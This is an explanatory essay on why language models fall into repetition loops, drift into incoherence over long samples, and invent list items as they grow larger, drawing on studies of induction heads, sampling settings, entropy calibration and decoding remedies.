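GPT-2 and most later language models process text in layers, each with several attention heads. For each token, a head assigns weights to that token and the earlier ones. The weights add up to 1, and the head passes on information mainly from the tokens with the highest weights. Some heads, called induction heads, give most of their weight to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token.

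A model might be given the text "Rain fell on Oslo. Rain", with each word and the full stop as separate tokens. In the standard account, a head in an early layer first adds information to each token about the one before it, so the representation of "fell" includes the fact that it follows "Rain". At the second "Rain", the induction head in a later layer gives a high weight to "fell" because it follows the first "Rain", and raises the probability that "fell" comes next.

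If the software picks "fell", the same process makes "on" more likely, then "Oslo", then the full stop. "Rain" followed the first full stop, so the induction head makes "Rain" more likely after the second, and the sentence starts a third time. Each copy also gives the head another place to copy from, which is the usual explanation for self-reinforcement.

Vaidya, Turek and Huth (2023), in *Humans and language models diverge when predicting repeating text*, observed this pattern in the smallest GPT-2. They gave it a 65-word passage three times in a row. On the second pass, two heads in layer 6 gave high weights to the word 64 positions back, the word the model should predict next. On the third pass, the same heads also gave high weights to the matching word 129 positions back. Induction-like attention appeared suddenly in layer 6 and continued through the last of the 12 layers.

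Training rewards copying because ordinary text repeats itself. Once an article has mentioned a surname, copying it is often the best way to predict the next mention. *Repetition In Repetition Out* (Li, Lan and colleagues, 2023) classified 300 repeated word pairs from Wikipedia articles. About half were grammatical, a quarter were tied to the article's topic, and a quarter were stock phrases such as "pair of". Hiding the earlier occurrence from GPT-2 noticeably lowered the probability of the topic pairs but hardly affected the other two kinds. A model can predict "pair of" from general knowledge of English, but it needs the earlier text to predict an unusual name.

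### People reading the same passage again

When GPT-2 copies earlier text, its predictions also stop resembling people's. Vaidya and colleagues showed 100 people passages of 40 to 100 words from spoken stories, one word at a time. Each passage appeared two to four times in a row, and about every 13 words the participants had to type the next word. The researchers compared the participants' accuracy with the smallest GPT-2's, after adapting the model to read whole words.

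For one passage, people's accuracy on each word correlated with the model's at 0.87 on the first reading, 0.24 on the second and 0.05 on the third. People improved modestly with each reading, while the model was almost perfect from the second reading on. Part of the drop in correlation is a ceiling effect, since a model that gets nearly every word right has almost no variation to correlate with people's accuracy. The ceiling effect does not explain why the model was more accurate than people.

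To find the cause, the researchers changed the heads in layer 6 so that the weight they gave to earlier words fell with distance, along the same kind of curve as human forgetting. They fitted the change to people's answers on one passage and tested it on the others. The model's accuracy on later readings moved towards the human level, and its predictions on the first reading hardly changed. On held-out words from the fitted passage, the error in matching human accuracy fell by 40%. This is good evidence that these heads cause much of the divergence, but the change also made the model worse at predicting other text.

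The participants knew that the passages would repeat, so the experiment shows only that people can't copy as well as GPT-2, not why writers avoid loops. A writer who has just written the same sentence twice can remember it but has no reason to write it a third time.

### When a loop has no exit

Once a loop has started, it ends only if the software picks a token that breaks it. Chen and Wang show how to calculate the chance of this. As long as the loop continues, the text is known in advance, so a researcher can compute the probability of every token in the next copy without any sampling. Suppose the text already contains n copies of a span with L tokens. The chance that the software completes one more copy is the product of its probabilities for the L tokens:

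Q(n) = q(n,1) × q(n,2) × … × q(n,L)

The chance of at least m more copies is Q(n) × Q(n+1) × … × Q(n+m−1).

If a model gives every token in a ten-token sentence a probability of 0.95, the chance of another copy under pure sampling is 0.95 to the tenth power, or 0.60. If the probabilities stay the same, the chance of five copies in a row is 0.08. But under top-p sampling with p at 0.9, the sentence's next token exceeds the threshold by itself, so the method discards all the others and raises that token's probability to 1. This happens at all ten positions, so the sentence is certain to repeat.

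Chen and Wang call such a position locked. For any p above 0.5, top-p sampling locks a position exactly when the next token in the loop has a probability of at least p. The model can leave the loop if even one position is unlocked. Suppose p is 0.9, one of the ten tokens has a probability of 0.85, and the next most likely token at that position has 0.06. Top-p sampling keeps both, so each copy has a 6.6% chance of breaking off there. At that rate, about half of such loops would last at least ten more copies. In practice, each copy tends to raise the 0.85 probability, and the position locks when it reaches 0.9.

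Greedy decoding always chooses the loop's next token if it is the most probable one, even if its probability is only 0.3. With top-p sampling, lowering the temperature reduces the probability the token needs to be certain to be chosen. If the software applies a temperature of 0.7 before top-p sampling with p at 0.9, the token needs a probability of 0.823.

With pure sampling, a model always has some chance of leaving a loop, but that doesn't guarantee the loop will end. If each copy of the sentence has a 40% chance of breaking off, the loop is certain to end, after an average of 1.5 more copies. If that chance halves with every copy, from 40% to 20% to 10% and so on, the loop has a 39% chance of continuing forever.

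After 200 copies, the typical chance of leaving a loop under pure sampling ranged from about 1 in 10 per copy in Llama 3.2 3B to about 1 in 6,300 in Qwen3 8B. The Llama figure is surprisingly high for a model whose typical token has odds of 400 to 1, but most of the chance of escape comes from the least certain tokens in a sentence.

Under top-p sampling with p at 0.9, 71% to 100% of the repeated spans, depending on the model, were locked at every position in all of the last ten copies. It took 5 to 71 copies for half of the ordinary sentences to lock. Chen and Wang supplied all of these copies, so the figures measure how firmly loops hold but not how often they start.

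A short context window doesn't end the loop either. A 20-token sentence fills GPT-2's 1,024-token window after 52 copies. From then on, each copy starts from the same context as the last, so greedy decoding must produce the same tokens forever. A longer window retains the original text for longer, but it also holds more copies of the sentence.

### How often chat-tuned models loop

Chen and Wang also let several open models write freely for up to 3,000 tokens, using the developers' recommended settings where available. They counted a loop when a span of at least four tokens occurred at least five times in a row and the occurrences together covered at least 60 tokens.

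Qwen3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B looped more often when prompted for structured text, such as tables, lists, logs or JSON, than when prompted for prose. The rate rose from 0% to 21% for Qwen and from 7% to 16% for Llama. Three other models were tested only on structured text, and their rates ranged from 1% for Gemma 2 9B to 34% for Phi-4-mini. Loops made up 44% of all the tokens that Phi-4-mini wrote. Structured text probably causes more loops because each record repeats the labels and punctuation of the previous one, so the text already contains partial copies before a loop starts.

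Even with the locks removed, 59 of Qwen's 360 texts and 54 of Llama's on the structured prompts were still looping at the token limit. When the researchers kept the recommended temperature of 0.6 but stopped discarding improbable tokens, the numbers fell only to 53 and 40. At a temperature of 1, they were 24 and 0. So the low temperature did more to sustain these loops than discarding tokens did.

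For the ten-token sentence, a temperature of 0.6 raises each token's probability from 0.95 to at least 0.993, which raises the chance of another copy from 60% to at least 93%. A loop like that can easily reach a 3,000-token limit without being locked.

On another set of prompts, Qwen3.6 35B looped 4.5% of the time, compared with 15.6% for the smaller Qwen3 4B. The larger model is also from a newer generation, so size may not be the only reason it looped less.

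### Training data or copying circuits

Researchers disagree about whether loops come from repetition in the training data or from the way trained networks copy. Li and colleagues argue that they come from the data. They sorted the passages in each of five text collections by how many two-word sequences recurred within them, split each collection into six parts of equal length, and trained a GPT-2 model on each part. Models trained on more repetitive text produced more repetitive output under greedy decoding. Their output was over ten times as repetitive as the training text.

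In a second experiment, the researchers hid a random portion of the repeated word sequences from the model's attention during training. On Wikipedia text, this cut the share of repeated two-word sequences in greedy output from 47% to 10%, while hiding the same number of randomly chosen words cut it only to 38%. The share in human text was 3.6%.

This experiment shows that learning from repetition is a cause of loops, but it doesn't separate the effect of the data from that of the network. When earlier occurrences are hidden during training, induction heads do little to improve the model's predictions, so it is less likely to develop them. Hiding the repeats therefore weakens both suspected causes at once. It also made the model worse at predicting human text, raising perplexity from 22.0 to 28.3.

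Self-reinforcement could also be partly an inference about the document. A page that contains the same sentence five times in a row may be a song, spam or the output of a faulty program, and in all of these a sixth copy is likely. A base model trained on many such pages would be right to give a sixth copy a high probability. This can't be the whole explanation, because Xu and colleagues found self-reinforcement in a model trained only on Wikipedia, where such pages are extremely rare.

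Evidence from inside the network suggests that more than one mechanism causes loops. In *Repetitions are not all alike*, Mahaut and Franzon (2025) gave Pythia models the first 50 characters of 16,000 human sentences. Under greedy decoding, 82% of the continuations ended in a loop. They then made a second set of prompts that contained each repeated span twice, and these prompts led the models to write the same loops.

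The output was identical, but different attention heads contributed to it. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, one head strongly promoted the loop after natural text but worked against it after the ready-made copies, while another promoted it only after the copies. Two heads contributed in both cases. After natural text, these two became fully active only once the model had written two copies, as expected of copying heads. Most of the other heads also contributed slightly to the natural loops.

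An induction head may therefore sustain a loop that it did not start. In the natural loops, the model already gave a high probability to the first copy of the repeated text, when there was nothing yet to copy. Some of this confidence may come from the researchers keeping only natural prompts that led to loops. They also estimated each head's contribution to the prediction, which is weaker evidence than switching the head off. Mahaut and Franzon cite other work suggesting that models repeat themselves when they lack the knowledge to continue, which would be another way for a loop to begin.

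Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, compares existing models trained on the same text collection, the Pile. He gave each model 96 random pairs of tokens and had it repeatedly predict the most probable next token from only the last two. This process ended in a single token repeating forever for 43% of the pairs with Pythia 160M but only 5% with GPT-Neo 125M, although the two models are similar in size. Larger models in both families showed the same contrast.

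If the training text alone determined how models repeat, these two models should have been more alike. But the test is very different from ordinary writing, and Vera Zúñiga warns that adding just nine tokens of context can change the result. He also says that comparing finished models can't refute an experiment like Li and colleagues', which changed the training and measured the effect.

The two explanations are compatible. Vera Zúñiga cites a 2026 finding by Aoyama and Wilcox that the frequency of repeated word pairs in the training text determines whether induction heads form. Repetition in the data leads the network to learn copying, and its induction heads then copy the model's own sentences. The evidence for the data as a cause is stronger because it comes from training experiments. But the data alone can't explain why the output is ten times as repetitive as the training text.

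### What size and chat tuning change

Li and colleagues also tested whether larger models repeat themselves less, using greedy decoding on OPT, an older family of open base models. Repetition fell sharply as models grew to 6.7 billion parameters but only slowly after that, and the 66-billion-parameter model was still very repetitive. This somewhat supports Holtzman and colleagues' conjecture that size alone would not solve the problem.

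Chat tuning helps more, but the effect depends on the training examples. In greedy output from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model, 48% of two-word sequences were repeats. Tuning the model on Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers, reduced that share to 15%. Tuning it on instructions made from Wikipedia text raised the share to 54%, and a mixture of the two sets gave 42%. The Alpaca data contained about half as much repetition as either of the others, and Li and colleagues conclude that this is why tuning on it reduced repetition.

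Length may also matter. Alpaca's answers are mostly short, and a model that has learned to stop after a few sentences produces less text in which a loop could start. Either way, the results fit the expectation that some failures in long generated text are worse in base models. They also show that a question-and-answer format alone does not prevent loops.

### Loops in reasoning models

Models that write out their reasoning before they answer are more likely to get stuck because they generate more text. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of starting a loop in every 100 tokens. The chance of a loop is 0.3% in a 300-token answer, but 9.5% over 10,000 tokens of reasoning. Mathematical reasoning also reuses the same expressions often, which gives the copying heads more repeated text to copy. Developers often recommend a low temperature for these models, which makes loops more likely too.

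Chen and Wang cite a 2025 paper by Pipis and colleagues that traces these loops to errors in what the model has learned. This could happen when the next useful step is hard to predict and a step that leads nowhere is easy to predict. Suppose a proof needs an unusual substitution, but the model gives it a probability of only 10% and gives 60% to checking the previous line again. Greedy decoding will choose the check. If the check finds nothing new, the proof is no further along, but the text now contains one more example of checking that line, which makes another check more likely. Chen and Wang also cite a 2026 paper by Duan and colleagues that links reasoning loops to self-reinforcing attention and uses a running statistic to detect them early.

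A loop in the reasoning can leave the user with no answer. With its default settings, Qwen3 4B finished reasoning within the 3,000-token limit on only 62% of the structured prompts. A remedy that stopped every verbatim loop from running to the limit raised this only to 66%, so these loops were not the main reason for unfinished reasoning. Many of the other texts may have needed more than 3,000 tokens, and some may have repeated the same ideas in different words, which a search for identical spans would miss.

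### Remedies and their costs

Some remedies change the training. Xu and colleagues took sentences from the training text, repeated them until they filled the model's input, and trained the model to lower the probability of each further copy. They report fewer loops and better text, without making the model worse at predicting human writing. But in the comparison by Li and colleagues, this method reduced repeated two-word sequences only from 47% to 44%, a far smaller reduction than hiding repeats during training achieved. The measure counts every repeated pair of words, which is somewhat unfair to a method that targets whole sentences.

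Most software instead applies a repetition penalty while the model writes. The simplest kind subtracts a fixed amount from the score of any token that has already appeared. Subtracting 1 divides the token's odds by about 2.7. Under top-p sampling with p at 0.9, this raises the probability needed for a lock from 0.9 to as much as 0.961. Subtracting 3 raises it to as much as 0.9945. A loop will still lock if its tokens become more probable than the raised threshold.

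A penalty that grows each time a token appears will eventually break any repetition loop, if it counts appearances over enough of the text. But it also penalises words and punctuation that every text needs. When Chen and Wang applied such a penalty to Llama 3.1 8B, few loops ran to the output limit, but the model produced 43% of the requested items, down from 66%.

A popular method called DRY, for "don't repeat yourself", penalises a token only if it would extend a verbatim match with earlier text, and the penalty grows exponentially with the length of the match. To protect formatting, DRY restarts its count of matching tokens at every line break, colon, quotation mark or asterisk. In a table or a list of short records, these marks are so frequent that the penalty never becomes large. Chen and Wang found 199 loops that persisted under DRY, and none had more than seven tokens in a row without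 such a mark.

An extra penalty closed this gap. It grows with the number of times the same continuation has already occurred, whatever marks the continuation contains. Five models wrote 1,800 structured texts under each method. With the default settings, 319 texts were still looping at the limit, compared with 150 under DRY and none under DRY with the extra penalty.

DRY also lowered accuracy by 2.5 to 14.2 percentage points on GSM8K and MATH-500, a set of harder mathematics problems. In one case, Qwen3 4B correctly derived (a + 5)(b + 2) but gave (a + 5)(a + 2) as its final answer. The loss may be smaller in larger models, since DRY's developers report almost no loss on GSM8K for a 70-billion-parameter Llama. Used alone, the extra penalty kept accuracy at about its original level and left only one of the 1,800 texts looping at the limit.

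All of these methods work poorly when the user wants repetition. Asked to copy a sentence or a chorus several times, Qwen3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B succeeded more than 90% of the time with the default settings and about 10% of the time under DRY. When a task required the same long note in every record, the models put extra spaces into the later copies, which broke the match and avoided the penalty.

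## Long samples that drift into incoherence

Under pure sampling, a base model tends to become less certain of the next token as it writes, and the text gradually turns into nonsense. This is the opposite of a repetition loop, in which the text becomes more and more predictable. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) includes an excerpt in which the base model Qwen2.5 14B, which was supposed to be continuing a Wikipedia article, has drifted to drinks with "autoimmune syrups", a maple syrup recipe and lemons personalised with heart graphics.

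Human text doesn't drift like this. A language model predicts the end of a long article about as well as the beginning, or slightly better.

### Comparing a model's uncertainty with its error

A model is entropy calibrated if its entropy on text it writes itself equals its log loss on human text. Write p̂ for the model's probabilities, Ŷ for a text the model wrote and Y for one that a person wrote. Then

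H = average of −log p̂(Ŷ)

L = average of −log p̂(Y)

calibration error = |H − L|

Both numbers come from the model's probabilities, one for text the model wrote and the other for text people wrote. A weather forecaster is calibrated in the same sense if they expect to be wrong by two degrees on average and are. Kang and colleagues found that, on short replies, base models were somewhat more uncertain about their own text than about people's. The gap can be much larger over a long text.

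In *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*, Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019) found that the entropy of a model's output rises as the text gets longer. They had four models generate long texts by pure sampling and measured the entropy of the 700th word. GPT-2 had a perplexity of 23.7 on human text, but the equivalent figure at word 700 of its own text was 61.2. An LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one word at a time, went from 58.3 to 93.1. The size of the increase varied a great deal, and the smallest, from 28.1 to 34.7, was in another model with the same general design as GPT-2.

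### How a tiny error can spoil a long text

Low log loss does not prevent this. Suppose a model's distribution differs from the human one by a KL divergence of ε per token. Over t tokens, the divergences add up to εt. A standard result, Pinsker's inequality, says that the average of any bounded quantity can then differ between human and model texts by an amount proportional to √(εt). When Braverman and colleagues applied this to entropy, they got a limit on the calibration error that Cao and colleagues shorten to

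ε + √(εt)

The short form leaves out constants, including the logarithm of the vocabulary size, so it shows how the possible error grows but not how large it is. The full version is so loose that, for a 1,000-word text, it rules out completely random words only if ε is below about 0.0005.

An example in the same paper shows that the looseness is unavoidable. A model writes exactly like a person, except that before each word it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of switching permanently to random words. This flaw adds at most about 0.001 to its log loss per word, which hardly anybody would notice in a test, yet 63% of its 1,000-word texts will end in random words. The increase is small because log loss is measured on human text, which never puts the model in the state where it writes random words.

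### One rare token

Real models don't have a switch like this, but rare tokens might act as one. Cao and colleagues explore the idea with a toy model. It trains by drawing m tokens at random and counting how often each appears, then writes by drawing tokens in proportion to those counts. If it writes a token that appeared only once in training, it derails, and its entropy stays higher by a fixed amount C for the rest of the text.

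The chance q of derailing at each step is the fraction of training tokens that occurred only once. If 500 tokens in a million were one-offs, q is 0.0005. About 22% of texts will then have derailed after 500 tokens and 39% after 1,000. While qt is small, the average entropy at step t is roughly

H₀ + qtC

where H₀ is the normal entropy. This is a steady climb, and the total excess over a text of length L is qC × L(L − 1)/2, so doubling the length roughly quadruples it.

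More training data should make one-offs rarer, but how much rarer depends on how common unusual tokens are. Suppose the frequency of the i-th most common token is proportional to 1/i^α. With α at 1, the 100th token is a hundredth as common as the first, and with α at 1.5 it is a thousandth as common. For a very large vocabulary, a classic result gives

q ∝ m^(1/α − 1)

With α at 1.5, the exponent is −1/3, so 1,000 times more data cuts the risk tenfold. With α at 1.1, the exponent is about −0.09, and the same increase in data cuts the risk only about 1.9-fold. When the tail is heavy, enlarging the sample keeps adding tokens that appear only once.

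The toy model can't literally describe a modern language model, which has seen nearly all of its tokens many times. Cao and colleagues suppose that the distribution of concepts and turns of phrase has a similarly heavy tail. A derailed text also never recovers in the toy model, but a real model returned to fairly good prose in the experiment with shuffled Wikipedia openings. Some recovery would slow the climb but might not change how it depends on the amount of data.

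### Size hardly helps on prose

Cao and colleagues tested 19 base models from four families, from Pythia 410M to Qwen2.5 72B. Each model received 128 tokens of a human text and continued it by pure sampling for up to 1,024 tokens. The researchers used 5,000 Wikipedia articles, 5,000 stories from the Reddit forum where people write from prompts, and 5,000 solutions to programming contest problems.

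In every family, entropy rose well above log loss, and the gap widened as the text grew longer. When the models wrote programs, entropy rose more slowly in larger models, but for articles and stories it rose at similar rates in large and small models.

They then fitted a power law relating calibration error to the number of parameters. An exponent of 0 means that size makes no difference, and a more negative exponent means that the error falls faster as models get larger.

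| | Wikipedia | Stories | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power-law exponent α of the text | 0.918 | 1.114 | 1.5 |
| Scaling exponent predicted by the toy model | +0.089 | −0.10 | −0.33 |
| Fitted, Pythia and Llama 2 | about 0 | about 0 | about −0.2 |
| Fitted, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 | about −0.13 | about −0.13 | about −0.35 |

Across all four families, the fitted exponent was around −0.05 for the two kinds of prose and −0.3 for code. Even with an exponent of −0.10, cutting the error tenfold would take ten billion times more data, which nobody could collect. At −0.3, it would take about 2,000 times more.

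On ordinary prose, larger base models accumulate this error almost as fast as small ones. They still write better, because their log loss is lower and their text starts out better. In the newer families, the error falls somewhat more with size. At an exponent of −0.13, a model with ten times the parameters has 26% less error, and going from the smallest Qwen2.5 to the largest, which is 144 times its size, would roughly halve it. Cao and colleagues suspect that newer models benefit from mid-training on cleaner, less varied text, but only Pythia's training details are public.

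The agreement with the toy model is encouraging, but it rests on only three text sources, two of which give points that lie close together. The prediction for Wikipedia is also outside the theory's range, because the formula assumes an unlimited vocabulary, whose frequencies can't add up to 1 when α is below 1. The theory also concerns the amount of data, whereas the experiment varied the number of parameters. The two are interchangeable only if developers increase both together, but they often train every model size in a family on the same data.

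Code may also be more stable because its tokens depend mostly on their near neighbours. In *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, Majumdar (2026) proves an upper limit on accumulated error for tasks where each token depends only on its near neighbours, and a lower limit for tasks where tokens depend on others throughout the text. He puts code in the first group and free-form writing in the second. That assignment is debatable, because a program can call a function defined hundreds of lines earlier. His paper also doesn't test whether these dependencies explain the difference in stability better than rare tokens do.

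### What entropy misses

Entropy is only a stand-in for quality, so Cao and colleagues also looked at the texts. They sorted excerpts from Qwen2.5 14B by entropy and printed three at random from the low, middle and high groups. The low group contained a list of tropical storms and an article about an episode of *The Office*, which they regard as repetition or copying from the training data. In the high group, an excerpt about alchemy was full of invented words, and another was scraps of web code and stray symbols. MAUVE scores, which compare a collection of texts with human ones, were also worst where entropy was very low or very high.

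The middle group, with an entropy of about 2.5 (a perplexity of about 12), read well. But one of these excerpts gives a game show's debut as August 13 and puts an event of "the following evening" on August 19. Entropy can detect text that is becoming incoherent, but it is little help in finding contradictions like this one, which GPT-2's stories were full of.

Averages can also hide failures, because loops in some samples and gibberish in others can cancel out and make a model look perfectly calibrated. *LangFlow*, a 2026 paper on a different kind of language model, similarly cautions that entropy does not separate how well a model's probabilities match the data from how coherent each text is. Loops may also explain an apparent conflict with Cheng and colleagues, who found that longer responses from base models tended to be more predictable. They compared responses of different lengths, and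 a text stuck in a loop usually runs to the length limit.

The samples are also short by current standards, so nobody can safely extend the curves to a whole novel. In the toy model, the climb levels off once nearly every text has derailed. All 19 models are open, the largest has 72 billion parameters, and none is among the strongest models of 2026. The probabilities also came from compressed copies of the models, and compression may have affected some sizes more than others.

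### Why users seldom see the drift

Chatbot users rarely see an answer turn into stray symbols, partly because the software seldom uses pure sampling. Top-p sampling removes most rare tokens, and a lower temperature makes them rarer still. At a temperature of 0.8, a token that was 5,000 times less likely than the most likely token becomes about 42,000 times less likely.

Cao and colleagues found that lowering the temperature brought entropy down to the level of the log loss but also raised the log loss. They treat log loss on human text as a measure of variety, since it penalises a model for leaving out things that people write. Top-p sampling does even worse by this measure, because a single token in the human text that it has excluded makes the log loss infinite.

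The temperature that brought the calibration error to zero was similar for large and small models. This fits the finding that they drift at similar rates, and it may be why people use much the same sampling settings for both.

The lost variety also accumulates over a text. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (2026) proves this for a simplified setting in which a fixed number of tokens would be valid at each step. To make invalid tokens less likely, the model has to concentrate probability on its top few choices, which also spreads probability less evenly among the valid tokens. Because the entropy losses add up across tokens, the effective number of different texts shrinks by a further factor with each token. If sharpening removes 0.1 nats of entropy per token, the effective number of different 100-token texts falls by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000.

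Instruction tuning has a similar effect. In the Qwen2.5 family, it lowered entropy and raised log loss, especially in larger models. In the largest, entropy on the model's own text fell below log loss on human text. Kang and colleagues found a much wider gap like this in chat-tuned Qwen2.5 models on Reddit. So a long, coherent answer from a chat-tuned model doesn't show that its base model has stopped drifting, because the tuning may have suppressed the drift by making the model's word choices much less varied.

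Llama 3 was an exception, because its calibration error seemed to increase with instruction tuning, although Cao and colleagues suspect a fault in how the software split the text into tokens. Kang and colleagues' results for the chat-tuned Llama 3.1 8B are mixed and don't establish whether the increase was real.

*Entropy in Large Language Models* (2026), a small study of models served online, offers weak support for overshooting. It estimates that text from two services, Mistral and Blablador, had less entropy per word than a large collection of American English. But it finds no effect of temperature, which directly controls how random the output is, so its estimates are probably too crude to detect such differences.

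### Calibration without the cost

Every common remedy raises log loss, which suggests that a model must either drift or lose variety. In theory it doesn't have to. Braverman and colleagues proved that one could fix the problem by applying a temperature to whole texts instead of single tokens. Raise the probability of every possible text y to the same power and rescale:

p_α(y) = p̂(y)^(1 + α) / Z

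Here α is an adjustable number, unrelated to the α of the power law, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. As α changes, the new model's log loss on human text changes at the rate

average of −log p̂ on human texts − average of −log p̂ on texts from p_α

This rate is zero at the value of α with the lowest log loss. The new model's own texts are then exactly as surprising as human ones, so the new model is calibrated. Since α = 0 gives the original model, the best α can't have a higher log loss than the original. But Z is a sum over every possible text, which no computer could calculate.

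Cao and colleagues replace this sum with a prediction. For each candidate token, they consider F, the total entropy the model would have over the rest of the text if it chose that token, and set the new probability in proportion to

p̂(token)^(1 + α) × exp(−α × F)

Suppose two tokens each have a probability of 1%, but the text that follows has 200 units of entropy after the first and 260 after the second. An ordinary temperature keeps them equally likely. With α at 0.05, the adjustment makes the second token 20 times less likely than the first. It can therefore penalise a rare word that would derail the text without penalising one that is merely unusual.

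Their procedure works backwards from the last token. At each position it picks the α that gives the lowest log loss, then trains a separate model to predict F for the previous position. They prove that if these predictors are accurate on new texts, the resulting model is calibrated to within a small error and its log loss is no higher than the original's. The proof shows that the trade-off isn't inevitable, but nobody could run the procedure, because it needs a separate predictor for each token at each position, or about 131 million for 1,024 positions and a vocabulary of 128,000.

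Practical versions look only a little way ahead. Braverman and colleagues used the entropy of just the next word after each candidate, which lowered the perplexity of an LSTM's long texts by almost 20 points. With another model, they compared continuations of a standard company disclaimer. The unadjusted model kept listing business risks, including "arrogance and complacency among financial analysts", while the adjusted one stopped much sooner. They had chosen openings on which the unadjusted model rambled, so the comparison overstates the benefit of the adjustment.

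*Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (Ahmed and Singh, 2026) presents EPIC, a decoding method that looks four tokens ahead. To avoid checking the whole vocabulary, EPIC first adds random noise to each token's score, so that picking the token with the highest total is equivalent to ordinary sampling. It then calculates future entropy only for the few tokens that could still end up with the highest total. In the paper's tests, EPIC's entropy stayed close to the log loss, while the entropy of top-p and similar methods did not, even after tuning.

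They also compared each method's stories with stories written using min-p, which discards tokens whose probability is below a set fraction of the most likely token's. A language model judge preferred EPIC's stories 58% of the time, compared with 54% for the best of the other methods. EPIC's stories also shared fewer phrases with each other than any other method's did, except those written at a temperature of 1.5, which were gibberish. On a random subset of the GSM8K mathematics problems, EPIC scored 85.4% and greedy decoding 79.3%. Every score in that test is a multiple of 1/82, so the subset may have held as few as 82 problems, in which case EPIC solved only five more than greedy decoding.

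Neither shortcut has the full guarantee of Cao and colleagues' procedure. Ahmed and Singh, and Braverman and colleagues, prove their results about looking a few tokens ahead for human text with one token from the model added. In a long sample, the model has written all the preceding text, and a slow drift may not show up in the next four tokens.

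## Lists with too few true answers: how failure changes with size

False statements in fluent prose are harder to spot than repetition loops or gibberish. In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) argue that a model falls back on either repetition or invention when it runs out of knowledge. In their experiments, stronger models repeated themselves less and made up more facts than weaker ones.

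### Asking for more answers than exist

One prompt introduces a list of 25 colours in the Olympic rings and stops after the number 1. The rings have only five colours, so a model that fills all 25 lines must write at least 20 bad answers. The researchers wrote 95 trivia questions like this, each with a short, complete list of true answers that are common on the web. They took another 100 list questions from an existing collection based on Wikipedia, then made a copy of that set with invented names as the subjects. One question in the copy asks for 25 manga by Haru Tanemura. The models also wrote biographies of 125 people, from the very famous to the very obscure.

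The test covered base and chat-tuned models from the Pythia, OLMo, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, mostly under greedy decoding. Pythia gives the cleanest comparison between sizes, because all eight were trained on the same text in the same way.

Ivgi and colleagues distinguish three failures. In verbatim repetition, the model writes the same text again. In what they call degenerate text, it follows a pattern with small changes, such as a run of web addresses that differ only in their last letters. In a hallucination, it states something plausible but false. Degenerate text is hard to count, so they scored each answer in a list only as correct, invented or repeated.

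When asked for 25 planets, one model listed the eight real ones, then Pluto, Ceres, Pallas, Vesta and Juno. It repeated the last four names to fill the remaining 12 lines. The score was 8 correct, 5 invented and 12 repeated, although the five "invented" answers are real objects that are not planets.

### Small models repeat, larger ones invent

Small models recalled few answers and filled most of the list by repeating them. Larger ones gave more true answers, but also more false ones. Longer training had the same effect. The 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia mainly repeated itself when it had trained on only 2 to 4 billion tokens, while later checkpoints repeated less and gave more false answers. Chat-tuned models also tended to give more false answers than their base versions.

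On the questions about invented people, false answers rose from about 15% in models with fewer than a billion parameters to over 30% in larger ones. The small models filled the other lines largely with repeats, so their lower rate was not a sign of greater honesty. None of the Pythia models declined to answer.

The chat-tuned Llama 3 70B was an exception. It gave fewer answers of every kind because it often ended the list early or changed the subject. But the share of its answers that were invented was slightly higher than in its base version.

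Within a single long output, models usually gave true answers first, then invented ones, then repeats. Llama 3 8B began a biography of the actress Elsa Pataky with mostly correct statements about her films and marriage. It then made up names for her parents, described the same films again in new words, and finally repeated whole sentences.

Ivgi and colleagues compared the order of answers in each list with 1,000 random shuffles and found a pattern far too strong to be chance. Part of that pattern is unavoidable, because an answer can count as a repeat only after it has appeared once. If a program draws names at random from a bag of 13 and puts each one back, the chance of a repeat rises from 8% on the second draw to 85% on the 25th, even though the program has no knowledge to run out of. The move from true answers to false ones is better evidence, because the scoring doesn't force the true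 ones to come first.

### Why random sampling replaces repeats with inventions

Reasoning models may loop because an easy step becomes more probable than a useful one that is hard to predict, and the same idea suggests why size might matter here. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, put it in a formula. If the easy step has probability p in the training data and the model can't tell which of n other steps is right, the lowest log loss comes from these probabilities:

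easy step: p

each of the n other steps: (1 − p) / n

In a list, the easy step could be repeating an earlier answer. Suppose a repeat has a probability of 10% and a small model splits the other 90% equally among 20 new names. Each name gets 4.5%, so greedy decoding picks the repeat. A larger model may have learned enough to narrow the new names to five, with 18% each. Greedy decoding then picks a new name, which will be false if the list has no true answers left. This explanation for lists is speculative, but it fits the ordering by size.

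It also fits the effect of random sampling. In the small model, the 20 names together have a 90% probability, so pure sampling will usually pick a new name even though greedy decoding never does. When Ivgi and colleagues raised the temperature for the largest Pythia, it repeated less and invented more. It also gave fewer correct answers, perhaps because sampling sometimes skips a true answer that greedy decoding would have chosen. Raising p in top-p sampling had a similar effect. At a temperature of 0.5, the larger models still invented more than the small ones.

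### A confident person who is wrong

When a small model names Pallas five times in a list of planets, a reader can see the failure at once, because no person would do that. A larger model's failure is harder to spot. Its list of 25 plausible manga titles could come from a confident person who is wrong, such as a fan with a bad memory or a student bluffing in an exam.

Inventing the titles is still a failure of imitation, because few people who couldn't name any of an artist's works would write a list of 25. People mostly write about subjects they know something about, so the training text probably contains many complete lists and few that break off because the writer ran out of answers.

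The model's probabilities may even be a reasonable prediction of the text, given what it has learned. A biography usually gives a date of birth, so a model that has not learned the date should spread its probability over thousands of possible dates. The false statement appears when the software picks one of them and writes it down.

### Lack of knowledge or pressure to fill the list

Ivgi and colleagues chose tasks on which the models would run out of true answers, then attributed the errors to uncertainty without measuring it. But a page headed as a list of 25 colours is likely to have 25 lines, so a good text predictor should continue the list even if it has learned that there are only five. The fixed length also makes some of the trade-off automatic, because a model that doesn't stop early must replace each repeat it avoids with either a true answer or a false one.

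The ordering still held when the researchers removed the number 25 from the prompt. As the Pythia models got larger, repeats fell from 16.4 to 9.7 per list and invented answers rose from 2.9 to 6.2. But base models rarely end a text by themselves, so some pressure to continue the list remained.

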